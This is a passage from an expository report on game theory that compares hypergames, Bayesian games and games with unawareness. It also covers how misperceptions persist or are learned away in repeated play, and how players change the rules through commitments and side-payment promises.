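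Some Bayesian games cannot be translated into simple hypergames. For example, a Bayesian game can represent a player who assigns probability 0.6 to one payoff table and 0.4 to another, but a simple hypergame cannot. Bayesian games are therefore more general as a formal system.

### Higher levels of perception

Sasaki and Kijima (2016), in *Hierarchical Hypergames and Bayesian Games*, extended the conversion to players who think about each other's perceptions. They create one type for player 1's view, another for player 2's view as player 1 sees it, another for player 1's view as player 1 thinks player 2 sees it, and so on. Each type is certain that the other player is the next type in the chain. The chain never ends, so the converted game has infinitely many types. Their result for best response equilibrium carries over. They also prove that an outcome in which every player takes a subjectively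 rationalizable action matches a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of the converted game, and vice versa.

Bayesian Nash equilibrium matches hyper Nash equilibrium in the 2012 paper but the more permissive subjective rationalizability in the 2016 paper because the two papers define types differently. In the 2012 paper, two types with the same table each expect to meet the other, so their actions must be best responses to each other. In the 2016 paper, each type expects to meet a new one further down the chain, so no two types' actions have to be best responses to each other.

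An analyst can apply either conversion to a player who believes that their own table is common knowledge, but the predictions may differ. Sasaki's three-action example included a table where every action is rationalizable but there is only one Nash equilibrium. If player 2 takes that table to be common knowledge, the 2012 conversion predicts Z, while the 2016 conversion allows X, Y or Z. So after translating a hypergame into Harsanyi's terms, the analyst still has to decide how consistent the players' expectations must be with one another.

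### Moves that a player never thought of

Harsanyi's second step treats a player who never thought of a move like one who considered it and dismissed it. *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) begins with a game that helps show what this leaves out. Player A moves first. If A goes down, the game ends and both players get 1. If A goes across, B chooses between going across, which gives A 0 and B 2, and going down, which gives A 2 and B 3. In one Nash equilibrium, A goes across and B goes down. But if A is unaware that B can go down, A expects to get 0 by going across, so A goes down and both players get 1 instead of 2 and 3.

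An A who knew about B's move, but thought it would be ruinous for B, would make the same choice. The two would respond differently if B mentioned the move before play started. An A who had never thought of it could now see where it leads, notice that B would gain from it, and go across. An A who had dismissed it would learn nothing new from the mention and would need evidence about what B wants. If B made the move during play, the A who had dismissed it would revise an opinion about B's preferences, while the A who had never thought of it would discover that the game included a move missing from A's model.

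Sasaki and Kijima accept this limit on their results. A player who is surprised in this way thinks "I didn't think of that!" and may decide that the new move is rather good for whoever uses it, which contradicts the prohibitively low payoff that Harsanyi's conversion assigns to it. They add that simple hypergames don't solve the problem of unawareness either, because the model is the same whether a player has ruled out a missing action or never thought of it.

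The usual mathematics of knowledge has a similar difficulty. It represents what people know by the set of possible states of the world that they cannot rule out. In 1998 Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini proved that such models cannot accommodate real unawareness if they also satisfy some plausible-looking axioms. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (Holliday, 2024) avoids this conclusion by slightly weakening one axiom. It also treats awareness as a notion in its own right, whereas much earlier work defined it in terms of knowledge.

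### Games with unawareness

Game theorists have built a separate family of models for players who may be unaware of some moves. Halpern and Rêgo use one game tree for the modeller, who knows everything, and further trees for the games that players might believe they are in. At every point in every tree, the modeller specifies what the player about to move is aware of and which tree that player takes to be the real game. A player's awareness can grow during the game, for instance when another player makes an unfamiliar move.

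In ordinary game theory, a strategy is a plan for everything that might happen. Players cannot plan for discovering something they have never imagined, so Halpern and Rêgo give each player a separate strategy for every game that the player might believe is the true one. In a generalised Nash equilibrium, each of these strategies is a best response, within that game, to the other players' strategies. A player who learns of a new move becomes, in effect, a different player, who must do as well as possible given the moves the earlier player made.

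Doubts about awareness can leave players worse off even if everyone is in fact aware of everything. Suppose A knows the whole of the small game but believes, with probability p, that B has not thought of going down. An unaware B would go across and leave A with 0, while an aware B could go down and give A 2. Going across then gives A at most 2(1 − p) on average, while going down gives A a certain 1. If p is below one half, there is an equilibrium in which A goes across and the players get 2 and 3. If p is above one half, A goes down and both get 1, even though B knew about the better move. For any value of p, there is also an equilibrium in which A expects even an aware B to go across and therefore goes down, so both get 1. B never has to move in this equilibrium, so planning to go across does not lower B's payoff.

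Halpern and Rêgo prove that every game of this kind has a generalised Nash equilibrium by reducing it to a standard game. They join all the trees into one large ordinary game, in which chance first picks a tree and every combination of a player and a game they believe they are playing becomes a separate player. The Nash equilibria of this large game correspond exactly to the generalised equilibria of the original. Like Selten's device, the reduction handles differences in belief by multiplying the players. Ordinary equilibrium mathematics therefore applies even to conflicts involving unawareness. But the large game is only a tool for calculation, since it contains moves that some of the people in the conflict have never thought of.

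Players can also suspect that there are actions they don't know about. A country at war may believe that its enemy has a new weapon without knowing what it is, and Halpern and Rêgo suggest that this might encourage it to seek peace. They represent the unknown action by a "virtual move" and attach the player's best guess at what would follow. They compare this to chess programs, which look a certain number of moves ahead and then estimate the value of the position. Players may also include virtual moves of their own, and delay a decision in the hope of discovering another option. Games that include virtual moves still always have an equilibrium.

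A further extension lets each player hold a completely different idea of the underlying game, possibly with little connection to the real one. This covers most of what a hypergame can express and adds the order of moves and changes in awareness.

Yossi Feinberg developed a related approach at about the same time. He lists what each player is aware of, what the player is aware that others are aware of, and so on, instead of drawing a tree for each view. He also assumes that overlooked players take a "default action", which depends on the context. Halpern and Rêgo object that it is often unclear what the default should be, or why two people who have overlooked the same player should assume the same one. Their objection also applies to Harsanyi's first step, in which the default is always to stay out. An overlooked firm, for example, may already be selling in the market, and the payoffs its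 rivals expect may depend on what it sells.

Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper started instead from a model of knowledge. Their model uses several sets of possible states, some described in a richer vocabulary than others, and a player who is unaware of something reasons within one of the poorer sets. They then added probabilities and defined a Bayesian equilibrium for players with different awareness. For games with several moves, *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025) describes the resulting structure as a forest of game trees, with one tree for each level of awareness. A player at a point in a richer tree may be reasoning about a poorer one. These models keep Harsanyi's probabilities but drop his requirement that everyone can conceive of every possibility.

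### Whether real players hold probabilities

Bennett's more basic complaint was that real players are not Bayesian at all. According to Brumley's summary, this makes Harsanyi's method hard to fit to reality.

Harsanyi's paper already contains part of a reply, because it defines a player's subjective probabilities in terms of the player's own choices and so does not require players to calculate them. A general who keeps two divisions in reserve against an attack in the north acts as if that attack had some probability, even if the general has never thought of a number. Sasaki and Kijima (2016) add that it doesn't matter to an analyst whether Harsanyi's account of the players is realistic, because the converted game gives the same predictions as the hypergame for the solutions they studied.

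The conversion also exposes a weakness in Bennett's position. A player in a simple hypergame is equivalent to a Bayesian who assigns only probabilities of 0 or 1. Assuming that a government is certain whether its rival is bluffing is hardly more realistic than assuming that it assigns a probability of 0.3 to a bluff. In higher-level hypergames, a player can recognise that others see things differently, but is usually certain about that too.

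Bennett's complaint is strongest for possibilities that a player has never imagined, and defining probabilities by choices does not help there. A commander who has never imagined an attack through a forest leaves the forest undefended, and so does one who has judged such an attack impossible. Under Harsanyi's definition, both would assign the attack a probability of zero, even though a single remark from a junior officer might change the first commander's mind and leave the second unmoved.

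### What each model is better for

Bayesian games are the better choice when players have doubts and the strength of those doubts affects what they do. For example, two firms that are unsure of each other's costs know that they are unsure, and each may change its price as its estimate of the other's costs changes. The model can also show how much a piece of information would be worth to them. However, someone has to supply the probabilities it requires.

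Hypergames suit cases where players are confident but mistaken, especially when an analyst looks back with access to both sides' papers. Harsanyi's theory assumes an observer who has exactly the information that all the players share, while Bennett's assumes an analyst who sees every player's perceived game and knows more than any of them. Historians are usually closer to Bennett's analyst, and they can often establish how a government ranked the outcomes without being able to assign any probabilities.

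Hypergames also take less work to analyze. If a player believes that their own table is common knowledge, the analyst only has to find the ordinary rationalizable actions in that table, whereas the 2016 conversion would require finding a best response for each of infinitely many types.

Sasaki and Kijima claim a further advantage, which is less convincing. They argue that existing Bayesian concepts cannot capture the strict equilibrium that Trencsenyi calls "strong", an outcome that is a Nash equilibrium of every perceived game. But when every player is aware of all the others, such outcomes are the Bayesian Nash equilibria of the 2012 conversion in which all types of the same player choose the same action. In the four-action example, this picks out (b, q), which is an equilibrium of both tables.

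An analyst can sometimes combine hypergames with games of incomplete information. In computer security, *Bayesian hypergame approach to equilibrium stability and robustness in moving target defense* (2024) does this to study defenders who keep changing the system that an attacker is trying to enter.

Games with unawareness are the most suitable when a conflict depends on who has thought of what and when they find out. They also take the most work. Halpern and Rêgo's basic model imposes twelve conditions on every tree, three more on the modeller's tree and ten on how the trees fit together, whereas a simple two-player hypergame needs only two tables.

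## What repeated play does when players hold different models

In a standard repeated game, the players know the payoff table, and it is the same every round. They can base their choices on earlier rounds, as when each nation in the arms race keeps disarming until the other arms. They may still have to work out what their opponent will do. *Belief Learning*, an overview of research on that problem, describes players who forecast the opponent's behaviour from the history of play and choose a best response to the forecast. These players revise their forecast from round to round while using the same table.

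In a repeated hypergame, each move also gives the other players evidence about the payoffs. If player 1 thinks player 2 would rather fight than give way, and player 2 gives way, player 1 may revise their model of the game before the next round. Players in standard game theory can also learn from each other's moves. Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson showed in 1982 that a small chance that one player is cooperative by nature can support long periods of cooperation, even in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, because a selfish player gains by imitating the cooperative type. But in such models everyone knows from the start which types are possible and only revises their probabilities, whereas a player in a hypergame may have given the true game no probability at all.

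### A repeated prisoner's dilemma and chicken

The earlier pair of tables, in which player 1 sees a prisoner's dilemma and player 2 sees chicken, shows how long such an error can last. This illustration is worked out from those tables and is not a published result. As before, t and l are the cautious actions, and b and r are the aggressive ones. The players choose simultaneously in every round, and each round counts a fraction δ as much as the one before.

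Suppose they start at (t, l), where each gets 3. Player 1 expects any breach to lead to (b, r) in every later round, since that is the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. Player 2 expects that whoever breaks the arrangement will have to give way from then on, which is an equilibrium of chicken. Although these threats differ, each player expects a breach to bring them 4 once and 2 in every later round, as in the arms race, so cooperating is at least as good whenever δ is at least one half. Two players this patient can therefore stay at (t, l) forever without seeing anything that reveals that their tables differ.

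Suppose player 1 plays b once by mistake. Player 1 assumes the arrangement is over and plays b again. Player 2 assumes player 1 will now give way, and plays r.

| | Outcome | Player 1 expects | Player 1 gets | Player 2 expects | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the slip** | (t, l) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **The slip** | (b, l) | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| **Next round** | (b, r) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

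Player 1 expected the clash and learns nothing from it. Player 2 is badly surprised, and what happens next depends on how player 2 explains it. If player 2 attributes it to another mistake and keeps playing r, the clash continues. If player 2 concludes that player 1 would rather clash than give way, l becomes the better choice, and play moves to (b, l), where player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 2. This surprises player 1, who expected r.

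A slip by player 2 would not have caused a clash. Player 1 would have answered with b, and player 2 would have given way because it was the one that broke the arrangement, so play would have gone straight to (b, l).

Player 1's mistake may be profitable. Player 1 gains 1 at once, loses 1 in each round of clashing, and gains 1 in every round after player 2 gives way. At δ = 0.9, a player 1 who knew player 2's real preferences would gain by breaching on purpose if player 2 kept clashing for seven rounds or fewer. The cooperation therefore depended partly on player 1 not knowing those preferences. Fully informed players could still cooperate, but they would need a different threat, because player 2 would not clash forever. At δ = 0.9, they could threaten to clash for two rounds after any breach, restart the two rounds if either player departs from them, and then return to (t, l). Player 2 would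 accept a payoff of 1 for two rounds to get back to 3.

### How a player can read a move

A player can react to an opponent's move in three main ways. A player who expected the move has no reason to change anything, even if their table is wrong. Player 1 was in this position during the clash.

If the move was possible but looked irrational, as player 1's second b did to player 2, the observer can suppose that the opponent made a mistake, has different preferences, or sees a different game. Sasaki and Kijima (2008), in *Preservation of Misperceptions*, describe three possible results. Players who discuss the matter may end up in an ordinary game that both see correctly. A player who begins to wonder how the other sees things moves to a higher level of hypergame, and one who keeps several possibilities in mind is in something like a Bayesian game.

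If the move was missing from the observer's table, the observer has to add it, then decide what it leads to and how much each player likes the result. The observer cannot do this by adjusting preferences over the old outcomes.

### Swap learning

Gharesifard and Cortés (2010), in *Evolution of the perception about the opponent in hypergames*, proposed a rule for updating beliefs about an opponent whose moves look irrational. Each player ranks the outcomes in the order they believe the opponent prefers them. The players move one at a time and watch each other. When the opponent moves from one outcome to another, the observer infers that the opponent prefers the new one. If the observer had ranked the old outcome higher, the observer swaps the two in the ranking; otherwise, the ranking stays the same.

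The same two tables show how this works when players take turns and look only a few moves ahead. The players start at (t, l). Player 2 expects no retaliation and moves to (t, r). Player 1 already thought player 2 preferred (t, r) to (t, l), so player 1's ranking of player 2's preferences doesn't change. Player 1 then moves to (b, r). Player 2 had ranked player 1's preferences, from best to worst, as bl, tl, tr, br, and now swaps the last two. Player 2 then moves to (b, l), and player 1, who had ranked player 2's preferences as tr, tl, br, bl, also swaps the last two. Both rankings are now correct, and neither player wants to move again.

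Gharesifard and Cortés define a function that measures the mismatch between a player's perception and the opponent's real preferences, and they prove that swap learning reduces it if the opponent is rational. However, the new ranking can have inconsistent stability properties. Their modified rule always produces a consistent perception, but they show that it reduces the mismatch only for a certain class of hypergames. A swap also changes how both outcomes rank against every outcome between them, even though the observer has learned nothing about those outcomes.

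*Stealthy strategies for deception in hypergames with asymmetric information* (2011) cites a result that, if players take turns, repeated play of any single game they both see converges to an equilibrium. The result concerns behaviour under a fixed view of the game, and it doesn't imply that different views will converge on the truth. The players may stop changing their moves before anyone makes the one that would have exposed a remaining error.

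An opponent who knows the rule can also exploit it. Suppose player 1 has learned that player 2 would rather give way than clash, so player 1 wants to leave (t, l) for (b, l). If player 2 moves just once from (b, l) to (b, r), accepting the worst outcome, player 1 will infer that player 2 prefers a clash and will see a reason to stay at (t, l) later. Player 2 must then avoid moving straight back to l, because player 1 would reverse that inference. Gharesifard and Cortés work out exactly when a player with full information can deceive an opponent in this way using moves that match the opponent's expectations until the last one.

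Other models let perceptions change between rounds. In *Adaptation Procedure in Misinformation Games*, misinformed players revise their view after each round. *Dynamic Hypergame for Task Assignment in Multi-platform Mobile Crowdsensing Under Incomplete Information* (2026) deals with competing platforms that recruit phone users to collect data. Each platform has to guess the others' preferences, and the misperceptions shrink as it estimates their strategies more accurately.

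### Misperceptions that survive

Misperceptions do not shrink if no player has a reason to revise their model of the game. Sasaki and Kijima call a hyper Nash equilibrium "stable" if it is an equilibrium of every perceived game. Trencsenyi calls this kind "strong". It interests Sasaki and Kijima because each player then sees the others act as expected. Some writers call such equilibria "hypergame-preserving" and those that bring a player unexpected information "hypergame-destroying".

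One example is a couple planning a date. The boy prefers boxing and the girl prefers a concert, but each would rather be together than apart. In the first version, he thinks she has no interest in boxing, and she thinks he has no interest in music. Each expects the other to insist, so he goes to the concert and she to the boxing. Both are surprised, and they will see the next date differently.

In the second version, she makes the same mistake as before, but he now believes that boxing with him is her favourite evening too. They both go to the boxing, as each expected. He gets 2 and she gets 1, though he thinks she gets 2. They may do the same on every later date if neither receives information without looking for it and both accept the outcome without frustration. A talkative friend would break the first condition. The second fails if he notices that she looks less happy than he expected,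 or if she gets tired of making a sacrifice he never acknowledges.

Sasaki and Kijima prove that when players misperceive only each other's payoffs, every stable hyper Nash equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium of the game they would play without misperceptions. So if they learned the truth, neither would regret their own choice, given what the other did. Both might still wish that they had ended up somewhere else. Sasaki, Hämäläinen and Saarinen (2015), in *Modeling Systems of Holding Back as Hypergames*, give the example of a Finnish husband and wife who would each like a more romantic marriage and think that the other would not. Their true preferences, from 4 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst, are:

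| | Wife is romantic | Wife is not |
|---|---|---|
| **Husband is romantic** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Husband is not** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each player believes that the other's best choice is to be unromantic whatever happens. The bottom right cell is therefore the only equilibrium of either perceived game, and each player sees the other behave as expected. If they knew the truth, the top left cell would also be an equilibrium, and both would prefer it. But correcting a misperception isn't always an improvement, because the couple at the boxing might then start to argue about where to go.

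Sasaki and colleagues compare a player's view of the game to a scientific hypothesis that experience has not yet refuted. In their model of repeated hypergames, players change their views only after an outcome contradicts them, so in some hypergames the players never correct any of their errors.

The prisoner's dilemma and chicken pair has no stable hyper Nash equilibrium in a single round. In repeated play, (t, l) becomes possible if the players are patient, and that outcome surprises neither of them. The incentives of a repeated game can therefore keep a misperception from being exposed, as it would have been in a single round.

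### Discovering new moves

Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, distinguishes learning, in which a player discards possibilities, from discovery, in which a player adds a possibility they had never thought of.

In Schipper's first example, player 1 can do a job herself or delegate it to player 2. She knows of two actions he might take if she delegates, and delegating looks better to her in either case. He also has a third action, which she doesn't know about, that gives him 10 and her 0. So she delegates, and he takes the third action. The existing solutions for games with unawareness, including Halpern and Rêgo's, all predict this. Schipper accepts the prediction for one round but argues that the outcome should not be called an equilibrium, because it cannot last. After that round, player 1 knows about the third action and will do the job herself.

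Schipper models repeated play as a discovery process. The analyst starts with a game and a description of what each player is aware of. The players choose strategies, and their moves may reveal actions to someone who had not thought of them. The next round has the same players, actions and payoffs, but each player is now also aware of what they have just discovered. This continues until play produces no further discoveries, at which point Schipper calls the game self-confirming.

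Every discovery process ends in such a game, because a finite set of moves allows only finitely many distributions of awareness, and players never forget, so the process cannot cycle. His main theorem is that every finite game with unawareness has a discovery process in which players always use rationalizable strategies, and which ends in a self-confirming game that has a self-confirming equilibrium in rationalizable strategies. In a self-confirming equilibrium, nobody discovers anything new, everyone acts rationally on the path that play takes, and everyone's beliefs fit what they observe, though their beliefs about what would happen off that path may be false.

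Players need not end up aware of everything. In a second example, player 1 has an additional action that player 2 has not thought of. She can use it only after he makes a particular choice, and he never makes that choice because, without her additional action, it looks worse to him than taking the 10. After one round she knows all the moves and stops delegating, so he never learns of her additional action. Both would do better if she told him about it, but the game gives her no way to do so. A single irrational move can change what both players know in the long run. If he had made the unattractive choice once, he would have seen her action and repeated the choice, and she would never have discovered how he could take the 10.

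Schipper deliberately leaves out the incentives studied in standard repeated games. His players are impatient and maximise only the current round's payoff, so they never choose a move to teach another player something for later. He does allow such teaching within a single game that lasts two rounds. In one such game, player 2 does not know that player 1 has an outside option. Player 1 can reveal the option by using it in the first round, then turn it down in the second. Player 2 can then infer that player 1 expects something better from playing on.

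Schipper also assumes that players know their own payoff at the end of each round, even from a move they have just discovered. He concedes that this is not always realistic, since Röntgen did not immediately recognise the dangers of X-rays after discovering them.

### When every hypothesis is wrong

In 2016, Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo instead modeled Bayesian players who learn from everything they see, but whose hypotheses may not include the truth. For example, a firm might assume that demand falls in a straight line as its price rises, when the real relationship is curved. However much data it sees, the firm can learn only which straight line fits best.

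In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is optimal given that player's beliefs, and each player assigns probability only to the hypotheses that best fit the data produced by the players' actual behaviour. The best-fitting hypotheses are those with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of what happens and its probability under the hypothesis. "Berk" refers to the statistician Robert Berk, who showed in 1966 that a Bayesian with only wrong hypotheses will come to concentrate on the closest ones.

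For example, suppose player 2 in the chicken table doesn't look ahead and considers only two hypotheses: that player 1 plays b 10% of the time, or 40% of the time. If the probability of b is p, player 2 gets 4 − 3p on average from r and 3 − p from l, so r is better as long as p is below one half. Player 2 therefore plays r under either hypothesis. In fact player 1 always plays b. Each b makes the 40% hypothesis four times as likely compared with the 10% one, so if player 2 starts out thinking the two equally likely, the odds after ten rounds are more than a million to one. Player 2 is then practically certain of 40% and expects 2.8 a round from r, but gets 1 and keeps playing r, so the clash is a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

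In Schipper's self-confirming equilibrium, a false belief survives because nothing contradicts it. Here player 2 sees contrary evidence in every round but keeps the false belief for lack of a better hypothesis. That is hard to believe in so simple a case, because ten b's in a row would happen about once in 10,000 times under the 40% hypothesis, and most people would start to doubt their whole model well before that. It is more plausible when the data are noisy, as they are for the firm that assumes a straight line.

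Sasaki and colleagues allow a surprised player to change to any other view of the game, but give no rule for choosing one. Esponda and Pouzo give a rule, but their players never go beyond the hypotheses they started with. Schipper's players can go beyond their original model, but only by seeing a new move.

Yaw Nyarko showed in 1991 that the behaviour of a learner with wrong hypotheses can cycle instead of settling down. In *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, Esponda and Pouzo extend their earlier idea to decisions whose effects carry over from one period to the next.

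Errors about other people can also prevent players from learning facts about the world. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2019), in *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, model a large population whose members try to learn such a fact from private signals and one another's actions. They eventually learn the truth if they are right about the distribution of tastes in the population, but even an arbitrarily small error about that distribution can make learning fail.

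### The cost of testing a model

Experience can correct a false model only if play reaches a point where the false model and the true one predict different moves. A slip may take the players there. Otherwise, a player has to try a move that looks like a mistake under their own model.

Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the husband should buy roses. His wife's view of him does not allow for this, so she may change her mind about what he wants and become romantic in return. If she really is unromantic, she will be mildly surprised and carry on as before, and he will have a disappointing evening but learn that he was right about her.

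The payoff a player gives up to run such a test varies a great deal. Suppose the couple's rankings are payoffs and the discount factor δ is 0.9. Buying roses lowers the husband's payoff that evening from 2 to 1. If his wife responds from the next round onwards, he gains 2 in every later round, which is worth 18 in total after discounting. He should therefore buy the roses if he thinks there is more than a one in 18 chance that he has misjudged her. A husband in a simple hypergame gives this no chance, so he never buys them. Sasaki and colleagues leave open how utility theory could explain why someone tries a new action without knowing what they might be missing.

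Player 1 in the prisoner's dilemma would have to take a much bigger risk. To find out whether player 2 would give way, player 1 has to break the arrangement. If player 1's table is right, the players will clash forever after, and player 1 loses 8 in total at the same δ. If player 2 is really playing chicken and gives way after one clash, player 1 gains 8.2. The test is therefore worth making only if player 1 thinks there is at least about an even chance that the table is wrong.

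## Formal models of changing the rules

The players discussed so far may misread the game, but they don't try to change it. Hedges's talk *Breaking the rules* quotes Abba Schwartz, who asked why the players, if they are so smart, are "playing this silly game" when they could change the rules and do better. The talk also quotes a complaint Kreps had made in 1990, in *Game Theory and Economic Modelling*, that game theory's techniques require "clear and distinct" rules. Kreps argued that if the theory cannot escape this limit, it is a very limited tool for some important economic problems. He hoped that theorists would adapt it to handle ambiguous rules.

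### The larger game and its regress

Game theorists usually handle a rule change by writing it into the model as a move. Suppose two firms can lobby for a new law before they compete. The analyst builds a larger game, in which the firms first lobby and then compete under whatever law results, and solves it like any other game. Myerson (1992) defends this approach in general terms, arguing that a critic who points out a missing factor is usually just asking for another model, and that the criticism counts against game theory itself only if no game could represent that factor.

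A game can represent a rule change as a move in a larger game, but the larger game also has rules, such as who may lobby, in what order legislators vote, and what a court must recognise as law. Players may contest each of these rules too, and representing that contest requires a still larger game. In the United States, for example, two thirds of both houses of Congress can propose an amendment to the Constitution, but the Constitution sets this procedure, so an amendment could change it. Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, credit James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock with raising the problem in 1962, and note that the two then avoided it.

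An analyst has to end the regress of rules about rules somewhere. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, take contract enforcement as given and study what players do within it. Barbera and Jackson look for a voting rule that would survive a vote held under that same rule. Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, starts from everything people can do, whether or not the rules permit it.

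The larger game also has to be common knowledge. Myerson reasons that if the players are at least as intelligent as the social scientist who studies them, they know the social scientist's model, know that the others know it, and so on. Hypergame theorists reject this conclusion, and their objection is especially plausible for rule changes. If only one of two firms has noticed that a technical standard is open for revision, adding the revision as a move models that firm's view well, but predicting the rival's behavior still requires a hypergame or a game with unawareness.

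Myerson warns that a social scientist could explain almost anything by appealing to the players' ignorance. That is a fair reason to try the shared larger game first, and to drop it only with evidence of what each side had noticed.

### Commitments, threats and promises

In the simplest rule change, a player acts alone and changes only their own options. A player can gain by giving up an action, because this changes what the others expect and therefore what they do. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) traces this idea to Thomas Schelling's work of 1956 and 1960.

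For example, suppose a seller makes either good or shoddy goods while a buyer decides whether to order. The seller's payoff comes first.

| | Buyer orders | Buyer does not order |
|---|---|---|
| **Good** | 3, 3 | 0, 1 |
| **Shoddy** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Making shoddy goods is the seller's dominant strategy because it is better in both columns. The buyer foresees this and does not order, so each gets 1. If the seller first gets rid of the machine that makes the shoddy version, and the buyer sees this, only the top row remains, so the buyer orders and both get 3. The seller is 2 better off after giving up its dominant strategy.

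Here the buyer gains as well, whereas in chicken a commitment helps only the player who makes it. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window where the other can see it, the other's best response is to swerve. Using the payoffs in the earlier table, the driver without a wheel gets 4 and the other gets 2. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, each gets 1.

A commitment works only if it is irreversible, the other player learns of it in time, and it suits that player's actual preferences. In the earlier hypergame, player 2 believes the game is chicken, but player 1 would rather clash than give way. If player 2 publicly gives up the cautious action, l, player 1 still plays b and the players clash. The steps that would have made the commitment convincing in a real game of chicken now prevent player 2 from backing down in later rounds.

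Schelling also studied conditional commitments. A threat commits a player to punishing an action by the other player, and a promise commits a player to rewarding one. In both cases, the player would not otherwise want to carry out the response. Suppose both players see the game as chicken and player 2 moves first. Without a threat, player 2 plays r and player 1 gives way, so player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 4. If player 1 can commit beforehand to answering r with b, player 2 does better by playing l, and player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 2.

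A promise works in the arms race. If nation B decides first, and nation A has committed itself to disarm if B does, B gets 3 by disarming and 2 by arming. B therefore disarms, and both nations get 3 instead of 2. To keep its promise, A has to pass up the payoff of 4 it would get by arming, whereas a player whose threat succeeds gives up nothing because it never has to carry out the threat.

Two players' conditional commitments may contradict each other. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise an item at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Nigel Howard avoided this problem in 1971 with a hierarchy in which commitments at each level refer only to those at lower levels. Kalai and colleagues' simpler solution is to let each commitment depend on the other player's commitment rather than on the action it leads to.

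In one example, a divorcing couple faces a prisoner's dilemma, and each spouse can hire a flexible or a tough lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible ones cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else. Hiring a flexible lawyer is therefore never worse than any alternative, and if both spouses do it, they cooperate in a single round.

Kalai and colleagues prove that in any two-player game, voluntary commitments of this kind can support essentially the same payoffs that the folk theorem allows in a repeated game. Players with enough ways to commit therefore do not need repetition to cooperate.

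Players may still fail to cooperate. If both spouses hire tough lawyers, neither gains by switching, so the hostile outcome is also an equilibrium. The theorem assumes a fixed set of possible commitments and somebody who rejects contradictory ones, such as the newspaper that prints the shops' advertisements. A change that helps every player may also hurt people outside the game. If shops promise to match any competitor's price, charging the monopoly price can become a dominant strategy for all of them, at their customers' expense.

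### Paying others to act differently

A commitment restricts a player's own behaviour. In Jackson and Wilkie's model, players can also change each other's payoffs. In the first stage, all players simultaneously announce binding promises to pay one another certain sums if certain outcomes occur. In the second stage, having seen all the promises, they play the original game. If vᵢ(x) is player i's original payoff from outcome x, and tᵢⱼ(x) is the sum that i has promised to pay j if x occurs, then player i ends up with

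Uᵢ(x) = vᵢ(x) + Σⱼ [tⱼᵢ(x) − tᵢⱼ(x)].

The sums cannot be negative, so nobody can tax or rob another player.

Many economists expect such bargaining to lead to an efficient outcome, which in this model means one with the highest possible total payoff. The expectation comes from Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that people with clear property rights and no bargaining costs would reach such an outcome by contract. Jackson and Wilkie test it on a prisoner's dilemma in which two people decide whether to contribute to something that benefits both:

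| | Contributes | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Does not** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Without promises, neither player contributes. If each promises to pay the other 2 for contributing, then contributing is at least as good as not contributing, whatever the other does. Both can then contribute, in which case the payments cancel out and each gets 2.

But these promises are not an equilibrium of the first stage. Suppose the column player promises 2 as before, while the row player offers to pay 1.1 for every contribution, including the row player's own. The game becomes:

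| | Contributes | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Contributes** | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| **Does not** | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

The row player now does better by not contributing, whatever the column player does. The column player's best response is therefore to contribute, which gives the column player 0.1 and the row player 2.9. The row player's promise to make a payment if it contributes cancels more than half of the column player's offer, which makes it credible that the row player will contribute nothing.

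Jackson and Wilkie define a player's "solo payoff" as the most that player could secure if nobody else could make promises. In this game it is 3, because a player can get 4 by free riding and pay the other just over 1 to keep contributing. They prove that, with two players, definite promises can support an outcome only if each player gets at least their solo payoff. The solo payoffs here total 6, but no outcome produces more than 4 in total. In every equilibrium, therefore, players choose their promises at random, and all the equilibria are inefficient.

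Slightly different payoffs can reverse this result. In the arms race from the start of this report, a nation that arms and pays its rival to stay disarmed gets 4 − 1 = 3, no more than it gets from mutual disarmament. Mutual disarmament is then possible by Jackson and Wilkie's full test, with each nation promising to pay the other 1 if it arms alone. Promises also work in Coase's example, where a steel mill harms a laundry but the laundry does not harm the mill.

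Promises of payment can even destroy a good equilibrium. Jackson and Wilkie describe a game in which both players get 2 at an efficient equilibrium, but each could get close to 3 by paying the other a little to move elsewhere. Once such promises are possible, the efficient outcome is no longer an equilibrium. Each player changes the payoffs for their own benefit, and both may end up worse off than if neither could change them.

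With three or more players, every Nash equilibrium of the original game survives, and promises can also support any outcome that everyone likes at least as much as some Nash equilibrium. The difference from the two-player case is that promises are harder to cancel. A player who promises to pay every other player a large sum M after taking a certain action has in effect given up that action. If there is only one other player, that player can cancel the commitment by promising to pay M back. If there are two others, whoever wants to cancel it receives only M but has to pay back 2M.

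The third player does not need a stake in the game and can just hold a bond, like the trusted third party who held the two prisoners' deposits in Wu and Soo's example. However, bad equilibria remain alongside the good ones, including equilibria where nobody contributes. And if all the players but one act together, they can still cancel the remaining player's promises.

The model holds fixed who is playing, what each player can do, and a legal system that enforces every promise. Jackson and Wilkie argue that the timing of offers has little effect on whether the outcome is efficient. *Alternate contracts for side payments* qualifies this claim by showing that, with two players, more efficient equilibria of a certain type survive if the players make their offers in turn. Players may therefore also have a reason to contest the procedure for making offers. Where side payments fail, Jackson and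 Wilkie expect other institutions to emerge, such as limits on the contracts people may sign.

### Voting rules that survive a vote

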